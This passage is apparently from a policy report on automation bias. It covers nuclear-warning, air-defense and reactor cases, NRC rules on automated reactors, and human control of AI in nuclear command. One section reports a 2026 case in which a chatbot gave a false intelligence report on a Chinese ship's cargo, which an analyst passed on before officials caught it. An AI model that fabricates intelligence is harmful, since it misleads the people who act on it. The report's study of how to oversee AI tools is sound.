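Petrov's case does support keeping a person between the sensors and the decision. A system that passed its conclusion straight up the chain of command would have reported an attack with the highest confidence. Petrov added a sense of how an enemy would behave and a suspicion of new equipment. Programmers could have written his sense of enemy behavior into the software as a rule, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand, and a rule to ignore small attacks would be dangerous if a small attack came.

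The case is much weaker evidence that a typical officer would have done the same. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system well, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right about them, the safeguard depended on who was on duty. Even if only one officer in ten would have doubted the alarm, there would have been a 10 percent chance that such an officer was on shift, and the story would look the same today. A single success is consistent with almost any value of c, the share of machine errors that people catch.

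The Soviet military did little to encourage other officers to act as Petrov had. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. If supervisors examine only whether officers followed procedure, officers learn that they take a personal risk by doubting the machine, even when they are right. An organization that wanted to rely on human judgment would have to reward it and be willing to forgive officers whose reasonable doubts proved wrong.

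### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an automated system for tracking and engaging aircraft. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them, but the system's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

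The case only partly fits the common description of people overriding a correct machine. Aegis showed the correct altitude and code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner; the crew chose the label. No one argued that Aegis was unreliable. Crew members called out altitudes that did not match their own consoles, and the captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, acted on what he heard.

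The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the equipment had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake largely to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit what the crew expected. The crew had heard warnings about F-14s at the airport the airliner took off from. One crew member suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but this did not change the outcome.

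The display made the mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude. A sailor had to read it from a small panel and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Later analysts have proposed another explanation, in which the system changed the aircraft's track number and gave the old number to a distant plane that was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate figures about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, it was a systemic failure of the kind Skraaning and Jamieson describe, where the parts all work but mislead operators in combination.

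The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He had a similar radar picture but was not in the gunfight, which suggests that someone less convinced of an attack could have read the data correctly. He did not challenge the Vincennes in time, so his judgment did not change the outcome.

Calling this algorithm aversion would suggest the wrong remedy. Training the crew to trust Aegis more would have done little good, because they already thought they were acting on its information. A line on the big screen showing the aircraft's climb would have given them better evidence.

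### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, US Army crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the software classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

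The Army asked its research laboratory why crews had been so ready to trust the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there who had worked on Patriot for decades, blamed how the Army had automated the job and prepared people for it. Designers had handed functions to the computer without working out what that left the crew to do. Training was mostly console drills, with little practice in judging whether a track made sense, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key seats. Crews learned from the prevailing culture to react fast and trust the system. Hawley concluded that supervising automation takes more expertise than operating by hand, and that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, even when the rules require human control.

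This explanation applies Bainbridge's argument to fatal accidents, and it is the best-informed one available, but it does not cover everything. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the software's criteria for recognizing an incoming missile were too broad, that the battery lacked proper communications with its headquarters, and that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew had seconds to act, believed they were the target, and had little evidence against which to check the computer's answer, so their decision may have owed more to poor equipment than to bias.

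In the second case, the order of events matters more than how much anyone trusted the system. By later accounts, headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. The soldiers apparently did not realize that following this order in automatic mode would allow the system to fire.

Culture also can't explain why these two engagements went wrong and others did not, because every US battery shared it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in its review of Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification would eventually make one a target. Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. A crew that always paused to question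 the computer might have spared the two aircraft but let one of those missiles through.

In the earlier model, the software's criteria determined how often the machine was wrong (e), and the culture Hawley described kept c low when it was wrong. A better classifier and better-trained crews would both have helped. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more oversight, and Hawley's evidence bears on whether they would actually exercise it.

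### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979 involved both kinds of mistake. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and water drained from the reactor's cooling system.

A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

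There was other evidence that the valve was open. The temperature in the pipe beyond it was high, which the plant's procedures treated as a sign of an open valve. The operators saw the reading but attributed it to a slight leak that had kept the pipe warm for some time. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping water would have helped too, but it was on a panel behind the main controls. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Looking at the evidence was not enough, as in the Berlin experiment, where some students followed a wrong diagnosis after checking every reading they needed.

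The second mistake was to override the emergency cooling system when it was working correctly. About two minutes into the accident, it started automatically and pumped water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. They took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, which is normally true, but not when water is escaping from the top of the tank.

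The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Instead, about half the core melted. The commission attributed the operators' actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the control room's design and the industry's failure to learn from earlier events.

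One such event had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They realized what had happened after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, it suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned that the same mistake at high power could uncover the core, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

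The case is often used to argue for leaving safety to machines, and its first hours support that argument. The automatic system made the right choice without understanding the fault, because its designers had decided in calmer conditions that low pressure should bring in water. But it could not stop the leak. A shift supervisor who arrived around 6 a.m., and had not spent two hours with the original diagnosis, suspected the valve when the many people already in the room had not, and operators closed a backup valve in the same line. This supports having a second person form a separate view. It may also explain why the second students in Skitka's experiment, who had sat beside the first all along, added so little.

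Theories of trust in automation do not neatly explain why the operators mistakenly believed the light and cut the cooling. They thought the valve was shut and the system was too full, and they accepted or rejected each signal according to whether it fit that view, not out of general trust or distrust of machines.

### The Chinese ship

In the most recent case, which involved generative AI, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the military began preparing to act on it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air, according to a summary of the CNN story by the news agency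 Report (2026).

An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. This probably mattered as much as the original error, because a commander who might ask for the evidence behind a chatbot's answer assumes that an analyst has already examined a report in the usual format.

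Officials looked into the report more closely just before the operation and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN's sources did not explain who these officials were or what made them look. A routine check may have worked, or somebody may have happened to ask a question. The difference matters a great deal for whether the next false report would be caught, but no public information shows which it was.

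The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false." The Defense Department told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. Three senators asked inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Until investigators publish findings, this case is much less certain than the others.

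If the account is right, the analyst made an error of commission, and the circumstances encouraged it. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and one source described similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The agencies use different tools under different rules and have no common standard for checking the output, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The analyst was not a warning officer, and the military had hours or days rather than three minutes. But such false intelligence could affect how likely a warning officer thinks an attack is, and so how much weight the officer gives an alert.

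### What cases can show

The table sorts the main cases by whether the machine was right.

| Case | Machine's output | What people did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Wrong | Took precautions, then rejected it | None in judging the data |
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong | Rejected it | None |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Right | Misread it | Looks like algorithm aversion, but nobody distrusted the system |
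| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong | Accepted it or did not stop it | Commission, if the crews had contrary evidence |
| Three Mile Island, valve light | Misleading | Accepted it | Commission |
| Three Mile Island, emergency cooling | Right | Overrode it | Wrongly rejecting a correct action |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Wrong | An analyst accepted it and officials later rejected it | Commission, which others caught |

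People trusted machines too much in some cases and too little in others, so a general lesson to trust them less, or more, would have made some of these cases worse. None of the main errors in the table is a plain error of omission, probably because of how cases become famous. Even a false alarm draws attention and leaves a record, but a fault that triggers no alarm and that an operator happens to catch on a routine round does not lead to a Senate inquiry.

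Explanations also come after the outcome, from people with a stake in it. In June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to appoint an outside commission because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone." Sagan complained that defense officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape, which an organization can fix without changing itself. Hawley's explanation is less convenient for the Army, which makes it more credible, but he too worked backward from two shootings. A random sample of Patriot engagements might have shown the same drills and trusting culture behind the successful ones.

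The record of ordinary days is even less complete, but Hart and Goldwater provide a rare partial count. From January 1979 through June 1980, NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about events that were not ambiguous or threatening. It held another 147, about one every four days, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that time, or five by GAO's count, led to a threat assessment conference. The crews settled nearly everything else at the first level.

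This may reflect excellent judgment, but no attack occurred in those 18 months, so a crew that dismissed every alert without looking would have had the same record. The count is some evidence of how often crews believed false alarms, but not of how often they would have rejected a true one. Tao's experiment has the same gap, since the AI never gave a correct warning in the final crisis.

If people evaluate 147 possible threats without a disastrous mistake, the chance of one could still be as high as about 2 percent per evaluation, at 95 percent confidence. The decades since without a mistaken launch lower that ceiling a great deal, assuming that conditions stayed comparable. However, they do not show whether launches were avoided because of careful crews, independent sensors or the absence of a severe crisis.

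Cases are better evidence about how errors happen. They show that experienced operators can accept a misleading light for more than two hours even when the stakes are high, which no experiment on students could establish. They also show how people caught the errors, when they did. In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, they used data that had not passed through the faulty computer, and at Three Mile Island the error was caught by someone who arrived after the accident began.

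To estimate c and a for real crews, a military or a regulator would have to record the uneventful cases too, noting for each alert what the machine reported, what the crew checked and what turned out to be true. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, because nobody had kept records of those incidents before June 1980.

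## What automation reactor regulators have allowed, and on what grounds

Before a new plant has any operating record, a reactor regulator has to decide how much automation to allow and how many people must supervise it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes that decision. If human-machine teaming has justified giving machines more work, it should appear among the NRC's reasons for its recent approvals.

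### Dividing the work

NRC staff use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review new control rooms. The applicant first lists the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the core after a shutdown. It then assigns each function to people, machines or both, a step called function allocation. For heat removal, operators could start pumps, an automatic system could start them, or water could circulate without pumps because hot water rises. Next, the applicant works out what operators must notice, decide and do, designs the displays and procedures around those tasks, and tests the result with crews in a simulator. According to Stein, the guide calls for applicants to justify each decision to automate, consider who will monitor the machine, and show that operators can take over by hand if it fails.

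The current edition dates from 2012, but its method for function allocation comes mainly from a 1983 study. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the NRC searched the research published since then for a better method and found that many of the newer ones are still qualitative and descriptive. The best-known starting point is the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. Fitts thought people were better at storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts, which is hard to defend today.

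The guidance also does not fully cover some arrangements that advocates of teaming propose, such as adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Dickerson and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the guidance adequate for judging how operators monitor such a system, but not for judging what should trigger a shift or how the operator's role changes.

New reactor designs complicate the division further because they rely on physical processes for some functions. An inherent safety characteristic is a property that removes a hazard, such as the nuclear reaction's tendency to slow down as the reactor gets hotter. A passive safety feature is equipment that works by gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences. In an accident, passive features can work without anyone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. Dickerson and colleagues warn that people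 can still disable a passive feature beforehand, for instance by leaving a valve closed after maintenance.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale designs small reactors that share a control room. US staffing rules did not cover more than two reactors run from one room. Read literally, they required a licensed operator at the controls for each fueled reactor, or up to 12 people for a 12-reactor plant. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators for 12 reactors. It later cut the number to three, including two senior operators, and NRC staff accepted that plan in May 2021.

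NuScale tested the smaller crew in a simulator, where two crews each ran three scenarios combining serious accidents with failures of the automation. In one scenario, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core, and in another, a single event affected every reactor at once. According to the NRC staff's evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its plan, the crews completed every task except a minor administrative one, which they dropped to deal with a fault. Average workload at each post ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, and scores for awareness of the plant's condition averaged 97 percent.

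These results show that three people could do the work. They are weaker evidence about automation bias, because the staff judged the crews on completed tasks, workload and awareness, which do not directly measure how often a crew caught the machine's errors or rejected its correct advice. Six successful runs are also too few for a regulator to rely on for the safety of 12 reactors, because even if each run counts as independent, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence.

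The NRC staff relied heavily on the reactor's design. Their approval applies only if the plant's safety analysis assumes no operator action in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. For rarer accidents, the plan allows only a few important human actions (two, for example), and one person must be able to recognize the need for each and carry it out from the control room. If a plant does not meet these conditions, its owner has to do further analysis.

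The staff accepted one gap in the test largely because of the passive design. The plan lets one of the three operators be elsewhere on the site, but all three started every test in the control room. When the staff asked about this, NuScale replied that the reactors would leave plenty of time for the third person to return. The staff agreed that the difference was not significant, because two people could easily handle the few actions that might be necessary.

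The control room's displays also mattered to the decision. They continuously monitor the main safety functions, sort alarms by importance and link directly to the right procedure. A license applicant will have to show that the finished control room keeps these features. The displays are the part of the decision closest to human-machine teaming, and they resemble the displays of ordinary automation that helped licensed crews at Halden.

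The staff also relied on the displays when they let NuScale drop the shift technical advisor, a post the NRC created after Three Mile Island to give the supervisor an independent view of an accident. They reasoned that the second senior operator could offer advice, and that the emergency procedures do not require a crew to diagnose the fault. But a second operator who has been watching the same screens from the start is less independent than an advisor with a separate role. The control room also has a separate safety display, fed by two independent sets of sensors, which would expose some errors on the main screens if an operator checked it.

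The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised this concern in their letter on the *NuScale Topical Report* (2021). The committee supported the three-person crew, citing the passive design, the displays, the simulator tests, and the 72 hours for which operators need not intervene in the accidents the design covers. But it cautioned that operators might become over-confident in the computer-driven interface, and recommended drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly as well as completely. The Berlin experiment with failing aids supports that advice. The committee also wanted an independent engineering expert to join the crew during the first startups, until operators had experience running several reactors at once.

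NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan as approved for use with NuScale's newer design. A company that wants to use the plan still has to request an exemption from the ordinary staffing rules. NRC staff have also accepted the process for designing the newer plant's control room, but NuScale has not finished designing the room.

### Plants that can do without their operators

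The NRC has since applied similar reasoning to advanced reactors in general. Part 53, its new licensing framework, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It distinguishes "interaction-dependent" plants, where operators must act to bring an accident under control, from "self-reliant" plants, which can control one without operator action.

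A plant's class determines who may run it. Operators of interaction-dependent plants need individual licenses, as they do at today's reactors. Self-reliant plants can use "generally licensed" operators, who will replace individually licensed ones there, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The class also affects how closely the NRC examines the control room. Morrow and Hughes Green describe a review that the staff can scale up or down, giving the most attention to designs where people contribute most to safety.

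Evidence about teaming cannot move a plant from one class to the other. A design is interaction-dependent if the crew has to act, however good its displays and crew training are. One that cools itself could be self-reliant even with poor displays, although the NRC would still expect good human-factors design wherever people support safety.

This protects a plant well from operators who miss something, since an error of omission does little harm if nobody needed to act. It protects less well against operators who do the wrong thing, such as those who throttled the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. A plant that is safe when its crew does nothing might not be safe if the crew shuts a valve, or follows a mistaken machine recommendation to shut it. Dickerson et al. point to a proposal from colleagues at the NRC that reviewers of such designs should evaluate how well the plant withstands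 human mistakes. That analysis would cover automation bias without reviewers having to predict how often operators will show it.

### Remote and autonomous microreactors

Microreactors produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts of power, and developers want to put them in remote towns, military bases and factories. Paying a full crew for each would be expensive. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a separate licensing framework for them, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. The NRC estimated that the rule would save industry and the agency $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounted future savings. It expects to be able to issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months of accepting a good application.

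To qualify, a developer must show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, about three years of natural background radiation. The reactor may contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). Both limits concern the consequences of an accident, and neither depends on how well people and machines work together.

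Plants that meet further criteria could again use generally licensed operators. The NRC would not require these operators to meet other operators' medical standards, because it does not expect them to have any role in safety functions. Plants whose operators need individual licenses could train them on something simpler than a full copy of the control room. Applicants could also propose remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, and *Part 57*, Devanney's commentary on the proposal, notes that in theory a plant could have nobody on site.

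The small possible dose is a good reason to accept less supervision, because an inattentive operator cannot cause a disaster if even the worst accident would barely harm anyone outside the site. This argument depends on the analysis of the worst accident being right. Developers may analyze only the worst accident they consider credible, which might leave out faulty software combined with a misled operator. In a fleet, one mistaken software update could also affect every reactor that the same person supervises.

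In its rules on drugs, alcohol and fatigue, the NRC cites research showing that members of small, isolated groups may hesitate to object to unsafe practices, and suggests that remote observers could watch very small crews by video. The same reluctance could stop an operator from questioning a colleague who has accepted a machine's answer.

Research on remote and autonomous operation is still under way, and the NRC asked for public comments on both. Morrow and Hughes Green list a 2026 technical report on each, and the one on autonomous operation considers whether reviewers need new guidance. They also warn that a highly autonomous plant is harder to design for people if operators may still have to intervene in a situation nobody anticipated. A plant where the operator's only control is a shutdown button avoids much of that difficulty.

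An executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026 for the final rule. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, Part 57 was still a proposal when the agency finalized a different regulation, which it called the first major change to its reactor rules under that order. That regulation lets developers support a license application with data from reactors they tested under the Department of Energy or the military.

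Seven new microreactor designs sustained a nuclear chain reaction for the first time in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). These were physics tests, and the five in the Department of Energy's pilot programs ran under its authorization rather than an NRC license. The tests provide almost no evidence about how people will supervise a reactor for months, though longer runs could provide some. Antares Nuclear plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027, and Radiant plans a test campaign equivalent to 60 days at full power for its one-megawatt Kaleidos. In August, the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

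### Confining the AI

All three decisions concern automation in general. Bye asks what it would take to accept artificial intelligence, and starts with a machine-learning program in the chemical industry. After training, it perfectly controlled the level of a tank that a conventional controller could not handle.

To judge whether a nuclear plant could use such a program, Bye asks the standard questions of nuclear risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. If the program has a limited set of inputs and outputs, engineers can test it thoroughly, which addresses the first two questions. A separate safety system that shuts the plant down addresses the third. The AI does not have to be safe, because the claim that the plant is safe depends on this older system. The NRC reasoned similarly at NuScale, where its approval depended on reactors that would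 cool themselves whatever the crew did.

Bye then considers AI with no such system behind it. Nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, while engineers may regard 94 percent correct answers as a good result. A program with that accuracy makes 60,000 errors per million answers. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since a wrong answer does not always cause a failure, but the gap is very large.

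Human supervision could not reduce the AI's errors from 60,000 per million cases to one, because operators would have to catch more than 99.998 percent of them. Korean crews in digital control rooms corrected about 26 percent of their own errors, and even a crew that caught 95 percent of the AI's errors would let 3,000 through. An independent shutdown system that failed once in 100,000 demands would fail in fewer than one case per million on average, even if it had to respond to all 60,000 errors.

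Good teaming can make an AI system more useful, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the system is safe. Bye nevertheless concludes that plants should not use AI in safety systems or the control loop without human oversight, and that designers should test the human-AI team before using it. He would accept full autonomy mainly where even the worst accident would do little harm, such as in a satellite or on the moon.

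Confinement works less well for AI that gives advice. A tank controller can affect only its valve, and the shutdown system takes no signals from it. An AI that filters alarms or suggests diagnoses affects what the crew believes, and the crew is part of the protection against the AI's errors. An automatic shutdown would still work, but a crew that had accepted a wrong diagnosis might then turn off the cooling. Confining an adviser would mean limiting what the crew could do on its advice, or keeping another source of information available to them. Bye suggests that an alarm-filtering AI might supplement the operators' own analysis, but operators with a convenient summary may stop doing that analysis.

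The type of AI matters too. Some machine-learning programs always give the same output for the same input, so engineers can test them much like ordinary software. Bye thinks nobody can completely trust large language models, which can invent answers.

### Which AI tools plants use

The nuclear industry has adopted AI mainly for off-line work, where its output does not directly change the state of the plant. The table is based on Bye's account.

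| Use of AI | Who or what acts on the output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the condition of equipment to plan maintenance | Engineers, with time to check | In use |
| Searching and sorting reports of past events | Engineers and other experts | In use, with large language models |
| Defending against cyberattacks | Security staff | In use |
| Filtering alarms or suggesting diagnoses | Control-room operators, in real time | Under research and discussion |
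| Controlling ordinary equipment | The equipment, in real time | Tested in the chemical industry; an open question for nuclear plants |
| Emergency shutdown | Safety systems, in real time | The industry does not seem ready |

Automation has its longest history in maintenance. In the 1990s, Halden researchers developed what people would now call machine learning to check instrument signals and calibration. In the last couple of years, the use of language models to search reports of past events has spread quickly. The people using them are not running the plant while they search, and they can look up the original report.

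An off-line error can still cause trouble later. Suppose a maintenance program wrongly indicates that a pressure sensor does not need recalibrating, and the engineer accepts this without checking. Months later, the operators read a false pressure during an accident. Even if they show no automation bias, they may be misled, because the engineer's mistake has corrupted the gauge they would use to check the machine. Bye notes that specialists already study faults that maintenance leaves behind, and that many are discussing whether such faults will become more important. They might, for example, if designers use AI and build in assumptions that prove wrong.

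An existing program can also cross the boundary if people start using it differently. If a tool for searching past events began to advise operators during a fault, or experts elsewhere used it while they adjusted the plant, regulators would have to treat it as part of the control loop. Users would then have minutes instead of weeks to check its results.

### When the reviewers use AI

Regulators could develop automation bias themselves if they use AI tools to summarize applications, flag anomalies, or check whether a design meets each requirement. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that nuclear regulators have good guidance on how plants should manage automation but have not applied the same discipline to their own reviews.

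Reviewers have advantages over operators because reviews take months, several people examine the same material, and staff must write down their reasons. But Stein thinks slow work has its own dangers. Reviewers may become used to a reliable tool over months or years, and those who stop doing routine checks may lose the skill to notice its errors. An application can be so long that reviewers find it hard to resist the tool's assurance of completeness. If a reviewer copies the AI's reasoning into the written record, the record could also disguise the problem.

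Stein proposes five safeguards:

1. A qualified reviewer forms an initial view of safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's conclusion.
2. The tool displays its uncertainty, assumptions and known limits prominently.
3. Every finding links to the requirement and the document it depends on.
4. Staff regularly do some reviews without AI, to keep their skills.
5. A named person answers for each judgment, and managers track how reviewers behave, including how often they accept the AI's findings and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

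The first safeguard takes a lot of resources, so Stein would reserve it for conclusions where a missed error could do serious harm. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which conclusions those are, and a reviewer who relied on the AI for that decision could miss the same problem twice.

Planted errors are the most informative of the measures in the fifth safeguard. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes to the AI's findings may be an early sign of bias, but the rate could also fall because the tool has improved. If reviewers always catch 80 percent of errors and the tool's error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, the share of findings they correct will fall from 8 to 1.6 percent, even though they are just as careful. Planted errors would show whether reviewers still caught 80 percent. Managers would also need to record how often reviewers rejected correct findings.

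Stein acknowledges that direct evidence for this warning is scarce because regulators have made only limited use of AI in reviews. Stein relies instead on evidence from medicine, aviation and the Patriot shootings, where people had seconds or minutes to decide. The effect on reviewers, who have months, could be much smaller, or it could build up slowly and be harder to detect. Stein presents the safeguards as precautions to adopt before habits form, and most would be good practice even if the bias proved weak.

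The conditions that protect reviewers are also changing. The proposed microreactor rule is meant to speed up decisions, and the NRC is narrowing what the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews. The committee had warned about over-confident operators at NuScale. Under a rule published on November 17, 2026, it would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would probably still review a first-of-a-kind staffing plan, but it might not review similar plans that follow.

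The NRC is also losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks," FedScoop reported. Those reviewers are the best able to assess a reactor themselves before looking at the AI's output.

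## What automation nuclear-weapon states have accepted, and on what grounds

The NRC publishes its reasons for accepting automation, but militaries keep most of theirs secret. The public record on nuclear command is limited to a few official sentences, interviews with retired officers, and arguments by researchers and former officials. It suggests that states base their decisions mostly on what they fear, and that human-machine teaming has little influence.

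### What machines already do

Computers have handled much of the routine work of nuclear command for decades. In early warning, they detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026) describes this arrangement as semi-automated in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

Horowitz and colleagues give other examples. In 1968, the United States introduced a system for sending orders to its forces. A person had to start the transmission, but the system could then finish it even if an attack destroyed the command centers. Moscow also had an automated network for sending orders. After the Cold War, both countries reportedly stopped aiming their missiles at each other, but computers could re-aim either arsenal in about ten seconds. That speed probably made leaders more willing to take the precaution, but it also made the precaution less effective. Russian missiles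 reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if someone launches them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

Much less is public about machine learning. Lin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody outside governments knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

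In March 2026, however, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Both statements could be true, since the command analyzes much data that never reaches the launch chain. Other projects are closer to missile warning. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

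Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had analyzed the subject two years earlier, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department. Some work continued, such as on cybersecurity for nuclear communications, but the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence and planning in Iran. These priorities could change quickly, and intelligence analysis can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear system.

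### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the only country known to have come close to automatic nuclear retaliation. Its system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand," was meant to ensure that its forces could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing largely on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe how it would have worked:

1. In a crisis, someone switches the system on.
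2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in a bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

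Accounts agree on this general design but not on what the Soviet Union built. Some former officials said that it studied such a system, and possibly developed it, but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much it did by itself. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) treat a semi-automatic version as established and say it may still be active in some form. That seems the most likely reading, and none of these accounts is good evidence that a machine could ever have launched the missiles alone.

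Former officers said Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. If the leaders trusted that retaliation would happen anyway, they would not have to launch on an ambiguous warning for fear of losing their missiles. On this reasoning, Perimeter would have made a false alarm like Petrov's less dangerous, because the leaders could have waited to see whether anything exploded. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which would make little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States.

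The officers in the bunker were in the loop, but they would have been poorly placed to catch an error because nearly everything they knew would have come from the machine. If a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications failure during a crisis, it would have looked to them as if the government had been destroyed, and they would probably have had no independent way to check.

### What governments have promised

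The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all made some public statement about human control. Lin and Kimball quote the wording.

| Who | When | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Whatever use it makes of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France, United Kingdom and United States | July 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
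| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| China and United States | November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

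The United States repeated its commitment in its report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. Russia's sentence, from its own report to the same conference, describes what Russia says it already does.

The American wording, and the wording shared with Britain and France, includes actions that inform a decision, which should cover warning and analysis. The US-China statement covers only the decision itself. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, would not call that statement an agreement and described it as the same sentence appearing in both countries' accounts of a meeting. Shanahan points out that the 2022 joint paper doesn't mention AI. An early draft of the US Political Declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

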